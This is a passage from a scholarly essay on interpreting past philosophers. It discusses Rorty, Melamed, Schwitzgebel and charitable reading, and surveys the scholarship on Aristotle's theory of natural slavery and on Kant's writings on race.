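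The blog post *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014) defends Rorty here. It argues that giving up the belief that such people could be persuaded would undermine the idea that rational argument can sway anyone, and that a brilliant person with very different presuppositions is the perfect person to try to convince. The argument has some merit, since Aristotle surely could have changed his mind about many things on hearing good arguments. But it does not follow that he would have changed his mind about slavery, or that the arguments that persuade us would have persuaded him.

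Rorty also admits that rational reconstructions will not converge. He expects that historians could ideally agree on what Locke would have said to a Hobbes who had lived a few decades longer, and a newly discovered manuscript could confirm their answer. But followers of Frege, Kripke, Popper, Whitehead and Heidegger will each re-educate Plato differently before arguing with him. This is another case of the indeterminacy of ideal selves. Rorty accepts it because each school is using Plato to think through its own problems, but it should worry anyone who offers the re-educated Plato as evidence of what Plato would have thought.

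Rorty thinks anachronism of this kind is unobjectionable if we are fully aware of it. We say that Columbus discovered America, although he believed he had reached Asia, and nobody is misled. That statement is true whatever Columbus thought he was doing, because it reports only what he did. The example doesn't justify saying that he believed he had discovered a new continent, which would be a claim about his state of mind. Similarly, we can say that Aristotle defended the ownership of people who could deliberate perfectly well. He would have disputed that description of most slaves, but it doesn't attribute our beliefs to him.

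Rorty acknowledges that when we say Plato "really" held some modern-sounding doctrine, we mean that in an imaginary argument with present philosophers he would have to fall back on a premise he never formulated, about a topic he never considered. A friendly reconstructor has supplied that premise, which only fills a gap in Plato's thought. For slavery, the reconstructor would have to supply the premise that there are no natural slaves, which contradicts Aristotle.

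In one respect, Rorty's approach makes it less tempting to correct past thinkers' views. He asks why we happily say that Aristotle had a false model of the heavens but hesitate to say that he was ignorant about essences, or Leibniz about God. He answers that we are being polite to colleagues who still believe in essences or God, whereas historians of astronomy have no colleagues who believe in crystalline spheres. Few philosophers today have colleagues who believe in natural slaves. By Rorty's reasoning, we should be able to say that Aristotle was wrong about slavery as calmly as we say that he was wrong about the heavens, without needing to attribute a better opinion to him.

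Respect for heroes may explain why people look for a more acceptable version of a past thinker. Besides the two kinds of reconstruction, Rorty describes large narratives that establish which questions and thinkers count as philosophical, and dull surveys that present every great philosopher as answering the same list of questions. He wanted to abolish the surveys but thought we could not do without the narratives, because we need heroes and want to tell ourselves detailed stories about how we might surpass them. He added that the victors write the history of philosophy and choose their own ancestors. Someone who has chosen Aristotle or Kant as an ancestor has a motive to want him to be presentable.

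Rorty is less careful about the word "meant". He finds it reasonable to say that Locke discovered what he really meant in his *Second Treatise* only after conversations in heaven with Jefferson, Marx and Rawls. Rorty thinks we grasp a statement's meaning by placing it in a context, and there are many contexts. He sees little to gain from restricting the word to what the author had in mind. But that restriction is very useful for attribution. If "what Locke really meant" can refer either to what he had in mind in the 1680s or to what he would conclude after talking with Rawls, the reader cannot tell which one a historian is reporting, and the separation that Rorty asked for disappears.

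### Melamed against charitable interpretation

Rorty also doubted that anyone could finish the historical work before starting the philosophical work. He argued that we will not know much about what the dead meant until we have worked out how much truth they knew. This idea is one source of the principle of charity, the rule of preferring the reading that makes a text more reasonable or more true. Some charity does seem unavoidable, since a translator who made every sentence of the *Politics* come out absurd would suspect the translation.

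Yitzhak Melamed thinks that historians of philosophy go far beyond this. In *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza* (2013), he describes their reasoning this way. A past philosopher says S, which is clearly unacceptable to us if taken literally. We admire the philosopher and cannot believe that so great a mind would say anything so foolish. We therefore attribute a different claim, S', to the philosopher, and S' may even be the opposite of S.

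Most of Melamed's examples concern Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677), who held that there is only one substance and that other things are "modes" of it. In 1984 Jonathan Bennett argued against reading these modes as tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the redness of one apple, on the grounds that tropes are nonsense. By 2001 he had decided that tropes were fine and that Spinoza's modes were tropes. Melamed asks why a change in Bennett's opinion of tropes should have changed what Spinoza had said in 1677. One could reply that a reader who thinks an idea is nonsense cannot seriously consider it as an interpretation, so Bennett's change of mind made the trope reading possible for him. He would still need evidence from the text that Spinoza intended it.

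The metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer distinguishes an extreme monism, on which the universe is the only thing that exists, from a milder one, on which it is the only basic thing and its parts depend on it. He recommends attributing the milder view to Spinoza, Hegel and others if the texts can support it, since the extreme view conflicts with truisms such as "here is one hand, and here is another". Melamed notes that Spinoza repeatedly says that parts are prior to their wholes, which fits badly with the milder view. Edwin Curley and Gregory Walski state the method even more openly, saying they would not attribute tremendously implausible views to the great dead philosophers without pretty strong textual evidence. Melamed replies that nobody should attribute any view to anyone without such evidence.

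The liberal Spinoza is closer to the cases of Aristotle and Kant, because the improvements made to him are moral. The historian Jonathan Israel credits Spinoza's school with a package of modern values, including toleration, democracy, and racial and sexual equality. Melamed points out that Spinoza wanted a national religion with senators as its priests, and would have let other faiths build only small, modest and dispersed houses of worship. Spinoza also wrote that women by nature do not have equal right with men, and he thought the state should lead people without their noticing. Melamed concedes that Israel's picture has some basis, since Spinoza criticized those who believe that nature produced different kinds of men and gave qualified support to democracy. But Spinoza supported democracy because he thought a large assembly was unlikely to agree on anything very irrational, which has little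 to do with equality.

Melamed makes three objections to the method. The first is that it judges implausibility by common sense, which people do not all share. He has no intuition about whether this is the only possible world, and he wonders what percentage of people must hold an intuition before it counts as common. This objection is weaker for slavery, about which nearly everyone now agrees. But that agreement is recent, and a charitable reader in a slaveholding society could have used the same method to attribute a more "sensible" opinion to slavery's ancient critics.

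His second objection is that charity keeps us from hearing thinkers from distant cultures, whose intuitions often differ from ours. The interpreter ends up finding his own views in other places and periods. His third is that charity deprives us of the main benefit of reading such thinkers, which is to meet well-argued challenges to our most basic beliefs. If we want to examine a view that Donald Davidson or Schaffer has already defended, we can read their own work.

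The second objection is about accuracy and applies directly to Aristotle. The third is about usefulness, and it gives us a reason to hope that a strange reading is correct, but not to believe it.

Melamed also warns against treating a past thinker's agreement with modern views as vindication. Leibniz held that space and time are relative, but he knew nothing of an upper limit on velocity, so his reasons were not Einstein's. The agreement is a coincidence, yet people praise him as if modern physics had proved him right. Anyone extrapolating from a past thinker's congenial statement therefore needs to look at the reason behind it. Spinoza's argument for large assemblies would not have led him to votes for women, however far he followed it.

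In one clear exception, Melamed lets an interpreter cautiously use charity to resolve explicit contradictions within the same text. Even then, the author may have contradicted themselves on purpose, changed their mind while writing, or never settled on a view. This exception could help an interpreter who finds Aristotle's remarks about natural slaves in the *Politics* inconsistent. It helps much less with Kant, whose universal principle and ranking of races mostly appear in different works. There, Melamed would want the historian to report the tension and consider several ways of resolving it.

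### Charity about truth and charity about reasoning

Peter Adamson, who hosts a long-running podcast on the history of philosophy, defends a moderate form of charity in *Rule 2 for history of philosophy*. He says we should assume that a text makes sense unless we have fairly strong reasons for doubt. Philosophers do contradict themselves and make mistakes, but we should say so only after trying hard to find a better explanation. He adds that any old text we can read has survived selection by earlier readers, so it is likely to be reasonably good.

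This is sound advice for a student who thinks they have quickly refuted Aristotle, but the argument from selection does not extend to slavery. For most of the time since Aristotle, the readers who copied the *Politics* lived in societies that accepted slavery or serfdom. They would probably not have discarded the book for defending slavery, so its survival is no evidence of whether the defence was a slip.

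In *Against Charity in the History of Philosophy* (2017), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects to Adamson's rule. He supposes that a text allows four interpretations, from A, the most sensible, to D, the weirdest. He reads old philosophy to get some distance from the assumptions of his own time, and he thinks D is the best choice for that purpose and A the worst. He calls this the Principle of Anti-Charity.

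Taken alone, this has the same weakness as Melamed's third objection, and Schwitzgebel anticipates the complaint about accuracy. He replies that charitable readers are usually the ones who depart from the surface of the text, by explaining that the author who wrote P really meant something else. He adds that what seems coherent or sensible varies between cultures, and that some authors, such as the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, may not have wanted a stable position at all. He also says that "philosophy is hard and philosophers are stupid", so we should expect even our favourites to miss obvious consequences of their beliefs. If great philosophers often fail to notice what their principles imply, the fact that one of Kant's principles condemns racism is poor evidence that he saw this.

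In the comments below the post, the two sides moved closer. Ralph Wedgwood distinguished two kinds of charity. One, which he associated with Davidson, interprets an author's statements so that they are true according to our own beliefs. The other, which he prefers, interprets them as the most rational things for the author to have said in the circumstances. Adamson suggested reading philosophers as if they managed to follow the norms of philosophizing they would probably have recognized. Schwitzgebel liked that idea, and also conceded to another commenter, Roman Altshuler, that a text must share quite a lot with our present beliefs to challenge them.

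Stern gives an example in *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?* where the two kinds of charity conflict. Suppose it was rational to believe in witches in the seventeenth century, since scientific and religious authorities said they existed. A woman accuses her neighbour of being one. If she believes the accusation, she is rational but mistaken. If she doesn't, she has no false belief about witches, but she is lying. A charitable interpreter has to decide whether truth or rationality matters more, and Stern isn't sure which to choose.

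Charity about truth favours any reading on which Aristotle did not believe in natural slaves. Charity about reasoning gives much less support to such readings, because a well-informed Greek could defend slavery without reasoning badly by the standards of his time. It might still lead us to repair a bad inference in Aristotle's defence of slavery, but that would make the defence stronger. People who invoke charity to remove the defence are therefore relying on charity about truth, and we have supplied that truth ourselves.

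Stern also explains why charitable interpretation is so attractive. Suppose a friend suggests meeting "this weekend", on Saturday the 4th, but the 4th is a Tuesday. You rightly assume that she means Saturday the 1st, because she is unlikely to think that Tuesday falls at the weekend. Here the sensible reading is also what she really means, because you both use the same calendar and she had already agreed to the weekend. Modern readers share no such background with Aristotle about whether one person may own another.

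### Presentism and the choice of questions

The dispute among professional historians over presentism partly overlaps with this topic, although it is mostly about which history to write and why. James Sweet, who like Lynn Hunt was president of the American Historical Association, reopened the dispute in 2022 with a column against presentism.

A historian can accept Armitage's defence of present-day questions and explanations without accepting any correction of Aristotle's views. We may ask what Aristotle thought about slavery because slavery matters to us, and modern economics may help to explain why Greek cities depended on it. Neither practice changes what he believed. Melamed is strict about attribution but relaxed about which questions historians choose. He says that the teeth of a twelfth-century Sumatran rhinoceros are, as mere facts, as good as Hitler's career, and that historians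 write about Hitler because they find him relevant.

Hunt's complaint about complacency applies to charitable readers as well as severe ones, since a reader who concludes that Aristotle was against slavery at heart can feel just as smug. Both judge Aristotle by how closely his views match their own. Skinner objected to the same habit in historians who praise or blame past writers according to how much they resemble us.

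### Reconstruction under its own name

These writers disagree about a great deal, but even the strictest of them does not object to open revision. Melamed says he has nothing against intentional, well-crafted anachronism, and mentions Shakespeare's Roman tragedies as a success. Rorty asks only that we know what we are doing. Stern imagines two books about Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century feminist philosopher. One reports what she thought, and the other announces that its author has updated her ideas, filled some gaps and played down what is out of date. Stern would want to read both, but nobody would want the second presented as if it were the first.

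Rorty requires the person making the reconstruction to be aware of the anachronism, but so must the reader, who may otherwise come away with a false belief about Aristotle. Stern thinks interpreters can unknowingly attribute their own ideas to the philosopher, so an account of what they changed is worth more than a sincere assurance that they have been faithful.

A useful label must therefore specify what has been added, removed or replaced. "A Kantian view" is too vague, because it could refer to Kant's own position or to a theory that keeps only his respect for persons. Charles Mills could openly revise Kantianism to address racial injustice without claiming that Kant would have approved. Fair attribution requires only an accurate label for a revision like his, which offers a theory for us to use.

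An extrapolation makes a claim about the thinker, so it needs evidence even when it is clearly labeled as an update. A writer who says "this is my updated Aristotle, and he rejects slavery" is honest about the update. But if the writer adds that Aristotle would have accepted it, the evidence has to come from what Aristotle wrote and how he argued.

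## Aristotle's texts on natural slavery

Aristotle's defence of slavery depended on premises about how people's minds work and on beliefs about what makes a life worth living. Anyone who claims that he would have given it up needs to know about both, because it is much less clear what evidence could change his mind about the beliefs about life.

Aristotle's defence of natural slavery takes up only a few chapters in the first book of the *Politics*. Schofield explains in *Ideology and Philosophy in Aristotle's Theory of Slavery* that Aristotle's main opponent there is Plato, who had suggested that kings, statesmen, householders and slave masters all practise a single science of ruling. Aristotle wanted to show that there are several kinds of rule, and he used the master's rule over slaves as the extreme case. He therefore left the theory of slavery sketchy, which has allowed interpreters to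 read it in very different ways.

### The argument in the *Politics*

In I.3 Aristotle mentions people who think that slavery is contrary to nature. They say that only convention makes one person a slave and another free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force (1253b20–23; these numbers give the page, column and lines of the standard Greek edition). He disagrees, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

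1. A household needs tools in order to live well, and some of these have to be living tools (I.4, 1253b23–33).
2. A natural slave would be a human being who by nature belongs to someone else, as a living tool (I.4, 1254a13–17).
3. Wherever several parts make up one whole, a better part naturally rules a worse one, and this benefits both (I.5, 1254a21–b16).
4. Some people are as inferior to others as the body is to the soul. Bodily work is the best they can offer, and they can follow reasoning but do not have it themselves (I.5, 1254b16–24). More precisely, they cannot deliberate (I.13, 1260a12).
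5. These people are natural slaves, and slavery is both beneficial and just for them (I.5, 1255a1–3).

Aristotle uses a thought experiment to argue that living tools are necessary. If shuttles could weave and picks could play the lyre by themselves, craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. Since tools cannot do this, somebody else has to do the chores if the master is to have time for politics or philosophy.

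Aristotle's definition of a natural slave does not imply that any exist. *Aristotle's Scientific Inquiry into Natural Slavery* (Karbowski, 2013) compares the definition to the first stage of a scientific inquiry as Aristotle describes it elsewhere. The inquirer begins with an account of what a word means, then asks whether anything fits that account, and looks for a deeper explanation of whatever does. Aristotle took familiar features of Greek household slaves, such as being someone's property, and added "by nature". He does not ask whether anyone fits this definition until I.5.

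Aristotle's argument for natural rule consists mostly of examples: the soul rules the body, understanding rules desire, human beings rule tame animals, and men rule women. Karbowski points out that these examples could show at most that some people are naturally subordinate. They could not show that anyone should be property, since Aristotle thought free women were natural subordinates but not slaves. So the argument depends heavily on the claim that some people cannot deliberate, for which he offers very little evidence. He says that nature intends to give slaves and free men different bodies, then admits that the opposite often happens and that the beauty of a soul is harder to see than the beauty of a body (1254b27–1255a1).

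Aristotle argues that slavery benefits the slave because a slave is a separate but living part of the master's body, and the same things are good for a part and for the whole (I.6, 1255b9–12). In III.6 he adds that the master rules for his own advantage and that the slave benefits only incidentally, because the master must keep him alive to go on ruling him (1278b32–37).

Aristotle's concession about unjust wars comes in I.6, where he answers Greeks who held that the law justifies enslaving anyone captured in war. He concludes that some slaves are not slaves by nature and some free people are not naturally free (1255b4–6).

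### What the natural slave cannot do

How we would correct Aristotle's psychology depends on what he thought was wrong with natural slaves. Heath starts from what Aristotle knew about foreigners, most of whom he took to be natural slaves. He knew that Egyptians had invented mathematics, Babylonians were good astronomers, and the Persian king Xerxes had organized an enormous invasion of Greece. He can't have believed that these people were unable to think for themselves.

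Heath concludes that the defect must be narrow. On this reading, a natural slave can work out how to reach a particular goal but cannot fit it together with everything else that matters in a good life. He might find food for a hungry person, for example, without taking into account that it belongs to someone else. He can still recognize good advice when he hears it. Heath compares this to his own trouble with puzzles about rotated shapes, where he cannot find the right answer but sees why it is right once someone shows him. The cause of the defect would be climate. Aristotle says that people in cold Europe have too much spirit (*thumos*, the source of anger and courage) and people in hot Asia too little, while the Greeks have the right amount (VII.7, 1327b18–31).

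Borçin's *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle* (2024) argues that natural slaves have a more serious defect, one that is inborn, permanent and not confined to ethics. Aristotle says that slaves "completely" lack the deliberative part of the soul, and he treats skilled craft as a kind of deliberation. A natural slave could therefore learn to assist a doctor but not become one. Borçin also denies that Aristotle took most foreigners to be natural slaves. Aristotle thought natural slaves could not form a state, yet he ranked the constitution of Carthage, a North African city, among the best. He does call foreigners "more slavish" than Greeks (III.14, 1285a19–22), but he uses the same word for free Greeks with bad characters.

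Carthage is a real difficulty for Heath. But Aristotle also cites the poets' opinion that Greeks should rule barbarians, and explains it by saying that a barbarian and a slave are by nature the same (I.2, 1252b5–9). He may not have had a consistent view. Schofield thinks Aristotle assumed, more or less without reflection, that most slaves in his own society were natural slaves, although his theory did not require him to.

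### Friendship, freedom and the will

A few passages fit the theory badly. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, since a slave is a living tool, but can be friends with him as a human being. He reasons that there seems to be some justice between any human being and anyone else who can share in law and agreements (VIII.11, 1161b3–8).

Schofield finds this compromise bogus, because calling the same person a slave and a human being leads to contradictory conclusions about how to treat him. Heath thinks the slave's humanity gives him some claims. If a master promised a slave freedom in return for good service, it would be unjust to break the promise, and Aristotle says elsewhere that we must not hunt human beings for food or sacrifice. But on Heath's reading, people are entitled to freedom because they are naturally free, not merely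 because they are human, so a master can be friends with a slave as a human being and still own him.

The same chapter of the *Ethics* has also seemed to contradict the *Politics*, because Aristotle says there that master and slave have nothing in common. Lockwood (2007), in *Is Natural Slavery Beneficial?*, replies that a common benefit requires two separate people, such as two sailors on a trading voyage. A hand and its body have no common benefit in this sense, because what is good for one is good for the other. Aristotle can therefore deny that master and slave have a common benefit and still say that the same thing benefits both. If Lockwood is right, Aristotle is more consistent than critics have thought, but no kinder to slaves, because he does not count them as separate people with interests of their own.

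In VII.10 Aristotle plans the farm labour of his best city. He wants slaves who come from different peoples and lack spirit, and says it is better to offer all slaves freedom as a reward. He promises to explain why later but never does (1330a25–33). The offer is puzzling if slavery is good for them. Jill Frank, whose view Borçin discusses, infers that slaves could become virtuous enough to deserve freedom, so nobody is permanently a natural slave. Schofield has a simpler explanation: natural slaves would usually prefer to be free, so the prospect of freedom makes them work harder, which is good for their masters. This explanation fits the context better, since Aristotle is discussing how to get useful and obedient workers. Borçin adds that natural slaves can survive on their own, even if Aristotle thinks they would live better with a master.

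Aristotle's will, which the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius preserved, forbids his heirs to sell the slaves who looked after him and instructs them to keep these slaves until the appropriate age and then free them, as they deserve. Schofield thinks that calling them natural slaves would be unconvincing, and that Aristotle failed to apply his theory to his own household. The will is good evidence that he could regard particular slaves as fit for freedom. But he kept them enslaved until he died, and he recommends rewarding good service with freedom in *Politics* VII.10, so the will does little to show whether he had doubts about slavery.

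### Correcting one premise at a time

If we could tell Aristotle that the people he took for natural slaves can deliberate as well as Greeks can, that would correct him much as evidence from a telescope would. Nothing in his method would prevent him from accepting the correction. In the *Physics* he explained what a void would be and concluded that there are none. On Karbowski's account of his method, he could have reached the same conclusion about natural slaves.

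If Heath is right, pointing to a slave's skill as a banker would not change Aristotle's mind about natural slavery, because he already allowed that natural slaves could be very clever. We would have to show him slaves or foreigners leading well-ordered lives, and he would judge what counts as well ordered. People are not very good at judging those below them. Heath cites a 1985 experiment by Ronald Humphrey in which people's places in a hierarchy affected how others saw their traits, even though everyone knew the places had been assigned at random.

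If Borçin is right, the banker is obviously not a natural slave, and Aristotle had the evidence in front of him. But Frey, in Church Life Journal, takes Aristotle to be describing people with severe intellectual disabilities. On that reading, Aristotle could keep the category of natural slave, as he did in the imagined case where he learned about such disabilities first.

Aristotle held that it is unjust to enslave anyone who is not a natural slave. If we persuaded him that there are no natural slaves, he would have to conclude that all actual slavery is unjust, including his own ownership of slaves. This would be a large change in his view, but he could make it without adopting any modern values.

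Correcting Aristotle's psychology would still leave his moral premise, that it would be right to own natural slaves if there were any. Heath addresses this premise separately in a footnote, where he says that he does not think anyone fits Aristotle's description, and that it would not be just to enslave them if they did. The correction would bring Aristotle to agree only with the first of these claims.

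Better reasoning might do more than better information to correct Aristotle's argument for natural slavery. Frey divides the argument into two steps. The first is that people who cannot deliberate well would often do better to follow someone who can, which is true of children and perhaps of some adults. The second is that they should therefore be a master's property and act only for his good, and Frey thinks nothing Aristotle says justifies this. Schofield similarly asks why masters should not rule natural slaves for the slaves' own good, as parents rule children.

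But Schofield also supplies an answer Aristotle could give, which is that children will one day have long-term purposes of their own, whereas natural slaves never will and so do best by taking part in someone else's. This does not seem a good enough reason to let one person sell another. Still, Aristotle might have been satisfied with it, and we cannot assume the gap in his argument would have been as obvious to him as it is to us.

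Telling Aristotle more about how slaves suffer might not refute his claim that slavery benefits them. On Heath's reading, the natural slave benefits by contributing to a better life than he could lead alone, which makes his own life objectively more worthwhile whether or not he is content. Aristotle does say that mastery benefits neither side if the master exercises it badly (I.6, 1255b9), so evidence of cruelty could lead him to condemn cruel masters while still approving of slavery under better ones.

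Aristotle would also still believe that some lives are worth more than others. He thought that the best life consists of virtuous activity, and that slaves and animals have no share in happiness (III.9, 1280a31–34). If he learned that slaves can deliberate, he would have to admit that some of them could become virtuous, but he could still believe that people who fail to become virtuous matter less. Callard points out that Aristotle denied citizenship in his best city to manual labourers, although they were neither slaves nor women. He would probably deny it to most freed slaves too.

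The last belief is that a good city needs other people's labour. Aristotle thought that nobody can become virtuous without leisure. On Heath's reconstruction, if there were no natural slaves, either everyone would have to work and nobody would have the leisure for the best life, or some people would have to enslave others unjustly, which would ruin that life in another way. Aristotle also believed that nature does nothing in vain, so he had a reason to expect natural slaves to exist. Without them, his theory of the good life would have a problem, so he might resist our evidence that there are none.

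Aristotle could have solved the problem by hiring workers. Lockwood notes that the virtuous man is rich enough to equip warships for the navy, so he could surely pay a housekeeper. Lockwood's explanation is that Aristotle thought a natural slave gained more from belonging permanently to a household than from temporary jobs, much as a car does better with one careful owner than with a series of renters. This reason no longer applies if there are no natural slaves, so hired labour is a plausible replacement, although Aristotle had a low opinion of that too and said craftsmen live in a limited kind of slavery (I.13, 1260a39–b1).

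We could also tell Aristotle about machines such as the automatic loom. He wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves, so this may be the correction with the clearest basis in his text. But it would not show that owning slaves is wrong.

The corrections also affect each other. If Aristotle learned only the truth about slaves' minds, he would have to choose between his leisure and his principles. If we also gave him looms and washing machines, he could give up slavery and lose almost nothing. He would then be more likely to agree with us, but his agreement would be weaker evidence of how much justice mattered to him.

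### Reasons and rationalizations

Aristotle may have believed in natural slavery because he grew up among slave owners, and worked out the reasons he gives in I.4–7 afterwards. This section has so far treated those reasons as the cause of his belief. If they weren't, he might have responded to a refutation just by looking for new ones.

Schofield examines this suspicion by asking whether the theory of natural slavery is ideological, meaning that it favours a group's interests and that people hold it because of their upbringing or interests rather than the arguments. To his own surprise, he concludes that it is not ideological to any interesting extent. Aristotle treats whether slavery is just as an open question, and his central argument does not assume that the slaves of Athens were natural slaves. A master who took the theory seriously would have to ask whether his own slave was too shrewd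 and purposeful to be one. Karbowski's account of Aristotle's method supports this conclusion, since he finds that Aristotle worked out his own position before turning to what other people thought.

However, Schofield does think ideology explains why Aristotle assumed that most actual slaves were natural slaves. Aristotle had a test that could have condemned much of the slavery around him, but apart from his will, there is little sign that he applied it to anyone he knew. If we extrapolate his views by imagining him with more evidence, he might not use that evidence either.

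Bernard Williams was harsher in *Shame and Necessity* (1993). In words that Lockwood quotes, he called Aristotle's defence of slavery "a disaster" and said that the one thing worse than accepting slavery is defending it. Williams thought that most Greeks considered slavery necessary rather than just, and saw becoming a slave as terrible luck. If so, Aristotle might have gone back to the ordinary Greek opinion if he had given up his theory, and kept his slaves with a worse conscience.

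### Readings on which Aristotle opposed slavery

Some scholars think that Aristotle does not need correcting because he was quietly criticizing slavery. Wayne Ambler argued in 1987 that actual slaves rarely or never meet Aristotle's standards for natural slavery, and that the standards are inconsistent with one another. In a passage that Borçin quotes, Ambler observes that the natural slave must be human but as far below his master as an animal is, and a natural part of his master but separable from him. Lockwood says that Ambler and Mary Nichols consider such contradictions deliberate.

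Steven B. Smith, a political scientist at Yale, defended a similar reading in a reply to Callard in Public Seminar. He notes that Aristotle presents the subject as a debate and casts doubt on every way of identifying a natural slave. According to Smith, Aristotle did not state his conclusion openly because he was a resident foreigner in Athens, he knew that the city had executed Socrates, and attacking slavery could have looked like a call for revolution.

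Ambler and Smith are right that the standards are strict and that Aristotle's account of them is confused, but there are other explanations for the confusion. Lockwood removes one of the main contradictions without supposing a hidden message, and Schofield points out that great philosophers are often inconsistent. It is also doubtful that criticizing slavery openly was dangerous, since Aristotle himself reports that people were calling it unjust, and at least one person, the orator Alcidamas, said that nature had made nobody a slave.

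The biggest difficulty for the view that Aristotle secretly opposed slavery comes from passages where he is not discussing its critics. In I.8 he calls it naturally just to make war on people who are meant by nature to be ruled but refuse (1256b23–26). In VII.10 he includes slaves in his best city and considers which ones would be least likely to rebel. A secret opponent of slavery did not need to write either passage. If they are explained as part of the disguise, then nothing Aristotle could have written in favour of slavery would count as evidence that he believed in it. Smith himself concedes that it is probably impossible to say what Aristotle's true views were.

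In *Justice* (2009), Michael Sandel accepts that Aristotle defended slavery but thinks Aristotle's own criteria can be used against it. For Aristotle, slavery is just only if it suits the slave's nature. Sandel argues that the need for force is a sign that it does not, because people who are suited to a role do not usually have to be forced into it.

This is a good argument against slavery, and it starts from an idea Aristotle accepted. But it also needs the premise that resistance shows a bad fit, which the passage about war in I.8 suggests he rejected. He expected some natural slaves to refuse, and thought masters could justly overcome their refusal by force. As Heath explains, a natural slave probably does not realize he is benefiting. So Sandel gives us a way to criticize Aristotle using his own ideas, but little reason to think Aristotle would have been persuaded.

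Callard recommends taking Aristotle literally, by which she means reading his words purely as statements of what he believed, rather than as moves in a political struggle where we ask whose side a speaker is on. She suggests thinking of him as a visitor from another planet, so that we can hear out his opinion that some people are inferior without feeling attacked. On this approach nobody needs to defend him, because we can disagree with him completely without treating him as an enemy.

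A literal reading has to include the awkward passages too. Callard says that Aristotle thought no one had the protection of human dignity, whereas later bigots only excluded some groups from it. This is slightly too strong, given what Aristotle says in the *Ethics* about justice towards anyone who can make an agreement. But her main point stands, because that protection is thin and did not stop him from defending slavery.

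Callard also says that Aristotle's ethics was empirical, in that he saw slaves and subordinate women and labourers around him and built what he saw into his theory. Although he would see a different society today, extrapolating from this method might not change his view. In a modern city, he would see some people studying philosophy and others cleaning the building, and he might well conclude that nature had suited each of them to their work.

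## Kant's texts on race and the dispute over them

Kant wrote and lectured about race for some thirty years, while also developing his moral philosophy. Scholars can look for a change of mind in this dated record, which we lack for Aristotle. They disagree about whether Kant's views on race changed and whether those views ever conflicted with his moral principles.

### The record

Kant published some of the relevant texts himself. Others are his own private notes or students' notes from his lectures.

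| Date | Text | How it survives | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1764 | *Observations on the Feeling of the Beautiful and Sublime* | Published by Kant | Hume's claim that no black person had achieved anything great, repeated with approval |
| 1775, revised 1777 | *Of the Different Races of Human Beings* | Published by Kant | First theory of four races |
| 1777/78 to 1793/94 | Lectures on anthropology | Students' notes | The ranking of races |
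| 1780s | Preparatory notes on anthropology | Kant's own notes | The ranking, with remarks on who can govern |
| 1782 and 1792 | Lectures on physical geography | Students' notes | Remarks on buying and using slaves |
| 1785 | *Determination of the Concept of a Human Race* | Published by Kant | Race as inherited skin colour |
| 1785 | *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* | Published by Kant | Persons as ends in themselves |
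| 1788 | *On the Use of Teleological Principles in Philosophy* | Published by Kant | Native Americans ranked below black Africans |
| 1795 | *Toward Perpetual Peace* | Published by Kant; drafts survive | Attack on European colonialism |
| 1797 | *The Metaphysics of Morals* | Published by Kant | Limits on settling foreign land; remarks on slavery |
| 1798 | *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* | Published by Kant | No ranking of races |
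| 1802 | *Physical Geography* | Edited by a former student | Whites called the most perfect race |

Ramsauer (2023), in *Kant's Racism as a Philosophical Problem*, notes that scholars dispute how far the 1802 *Physical Geography* is Kant's own text. A student's notes are also weak evidence that Kant said any particular sentence. But the racial ranking appears in many sets of notes, and Kant referred to it in print in 1788, so nobody in the debate seriously doubts that he held it in the 1780s.

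Kant developed his theory of race to explain a question in natural history: why human beings looked different if they had common ancestors. He believed they did have common ancestors because people of every colour can have fertile children together. According to *Tutelage or assimilation?*, an article in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, he supposed that the first humans carried "germs" for all the later races, and that each of four climates had developed some of these germs and permanently suppressed the others.

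A theory like this need not rank anyone, but Kant ranked the four colours by attaching claims about character and intellect to them. Lu-Adler (2022), in *Kant and Slavery*, traces how he did this for black Africans. In the 1770s he wrote that the easy life of a hot climate had made them lazy. By 1788 he thought they lacked an inner drive to activity, and that this lack was as permanent as their skin colour. He used the idea to explain a report by James Tobin, a merchant who opposed abolition, that freed slaves all became tramps.

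In his lectures and notes, Kant credited whites with every talent. He thought the people of India could learn the arts but not abstract concepts, that black people could be trained only as servants, and that Native Americans could acquire no culture at all. Kleingeld's *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship* (2024) shows that Kant drew political conclusions from these views. He wrote that Native Americans and black people could not govern themselves and served only as slaves. He told students that India would be happier under a European ruler, and he discussed which African peoples were the most desirable as slaves.

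Kant published the *Groundwork* in the middle of these years. In it he argued that every rational being exists as an end in itself. He also argued that we must never use humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, a principle that slave owners seem to violate.

Kant's tone changed in 1795. As late as 1792 he had told students how many slaves worked on various Caribbean sugar islands, adding that only black people "were created for" such labour. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* he called the same islands the place of "the cruelest and most calculated slavery". He accused European states of horrifying injustice in America, Africa and Asia, where they "counted the inhabitants as nothing". He also introduced cosmopolitan right, a body of law for dealings between states and foreigners, which allows visitors to present themselves in a foreign land but not to conquer it. In a 1797 book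 he added that nobody may settle on land that others use unless they agree to it by treaty. He did not restate or withdraw his ranking of the races in either book.

### Two readings of Kant in the 1780s

In 2007, Kleingeld named the two standard readings of this record. According to one, Kant was an inconsistent universalist, whose racism contradicted his view that basic moral principles hold for all human beings. According to the other, he was a consistent inegalitarian, who never meant his principles to protect non-white people fully.

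In her 2019 essay on Kant's sexism and racism, Kleingeld argues that Kant's acceptance of racial slavery contradicts his own principle that nobody may use a human being merely as a means. Kant wrote in 1785 that all races share the properties essential to human beings. He thought that one of these properties was a rational nature, and that the principle holds because human beings have it. People who own slaves use them merely as means.

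Most Kant scholars, including Thomas Hill, Bernard Boxill and Lucy Allais, favour some version of this reading. Allais agrees that Kant's missing something so obvious is striking, but she thinks we can learn from it how racism works. In her view, racism can pervade a person's beliefs and resist evidence so well that the person fails to notice plain contradictions.

Charles Mills found this incredible. He argued that "a contradiction so flagrant" would have struck anyone of minimal intelligence, let alone one of the smartest philosophers in history. He concluded that Kant tacitly divided human beings into persons, who were white men, and "sub-persons", and that his principles applied fully only to persons. Mills admitted that this distinction was his own reconstruction and that Kant never stated it.

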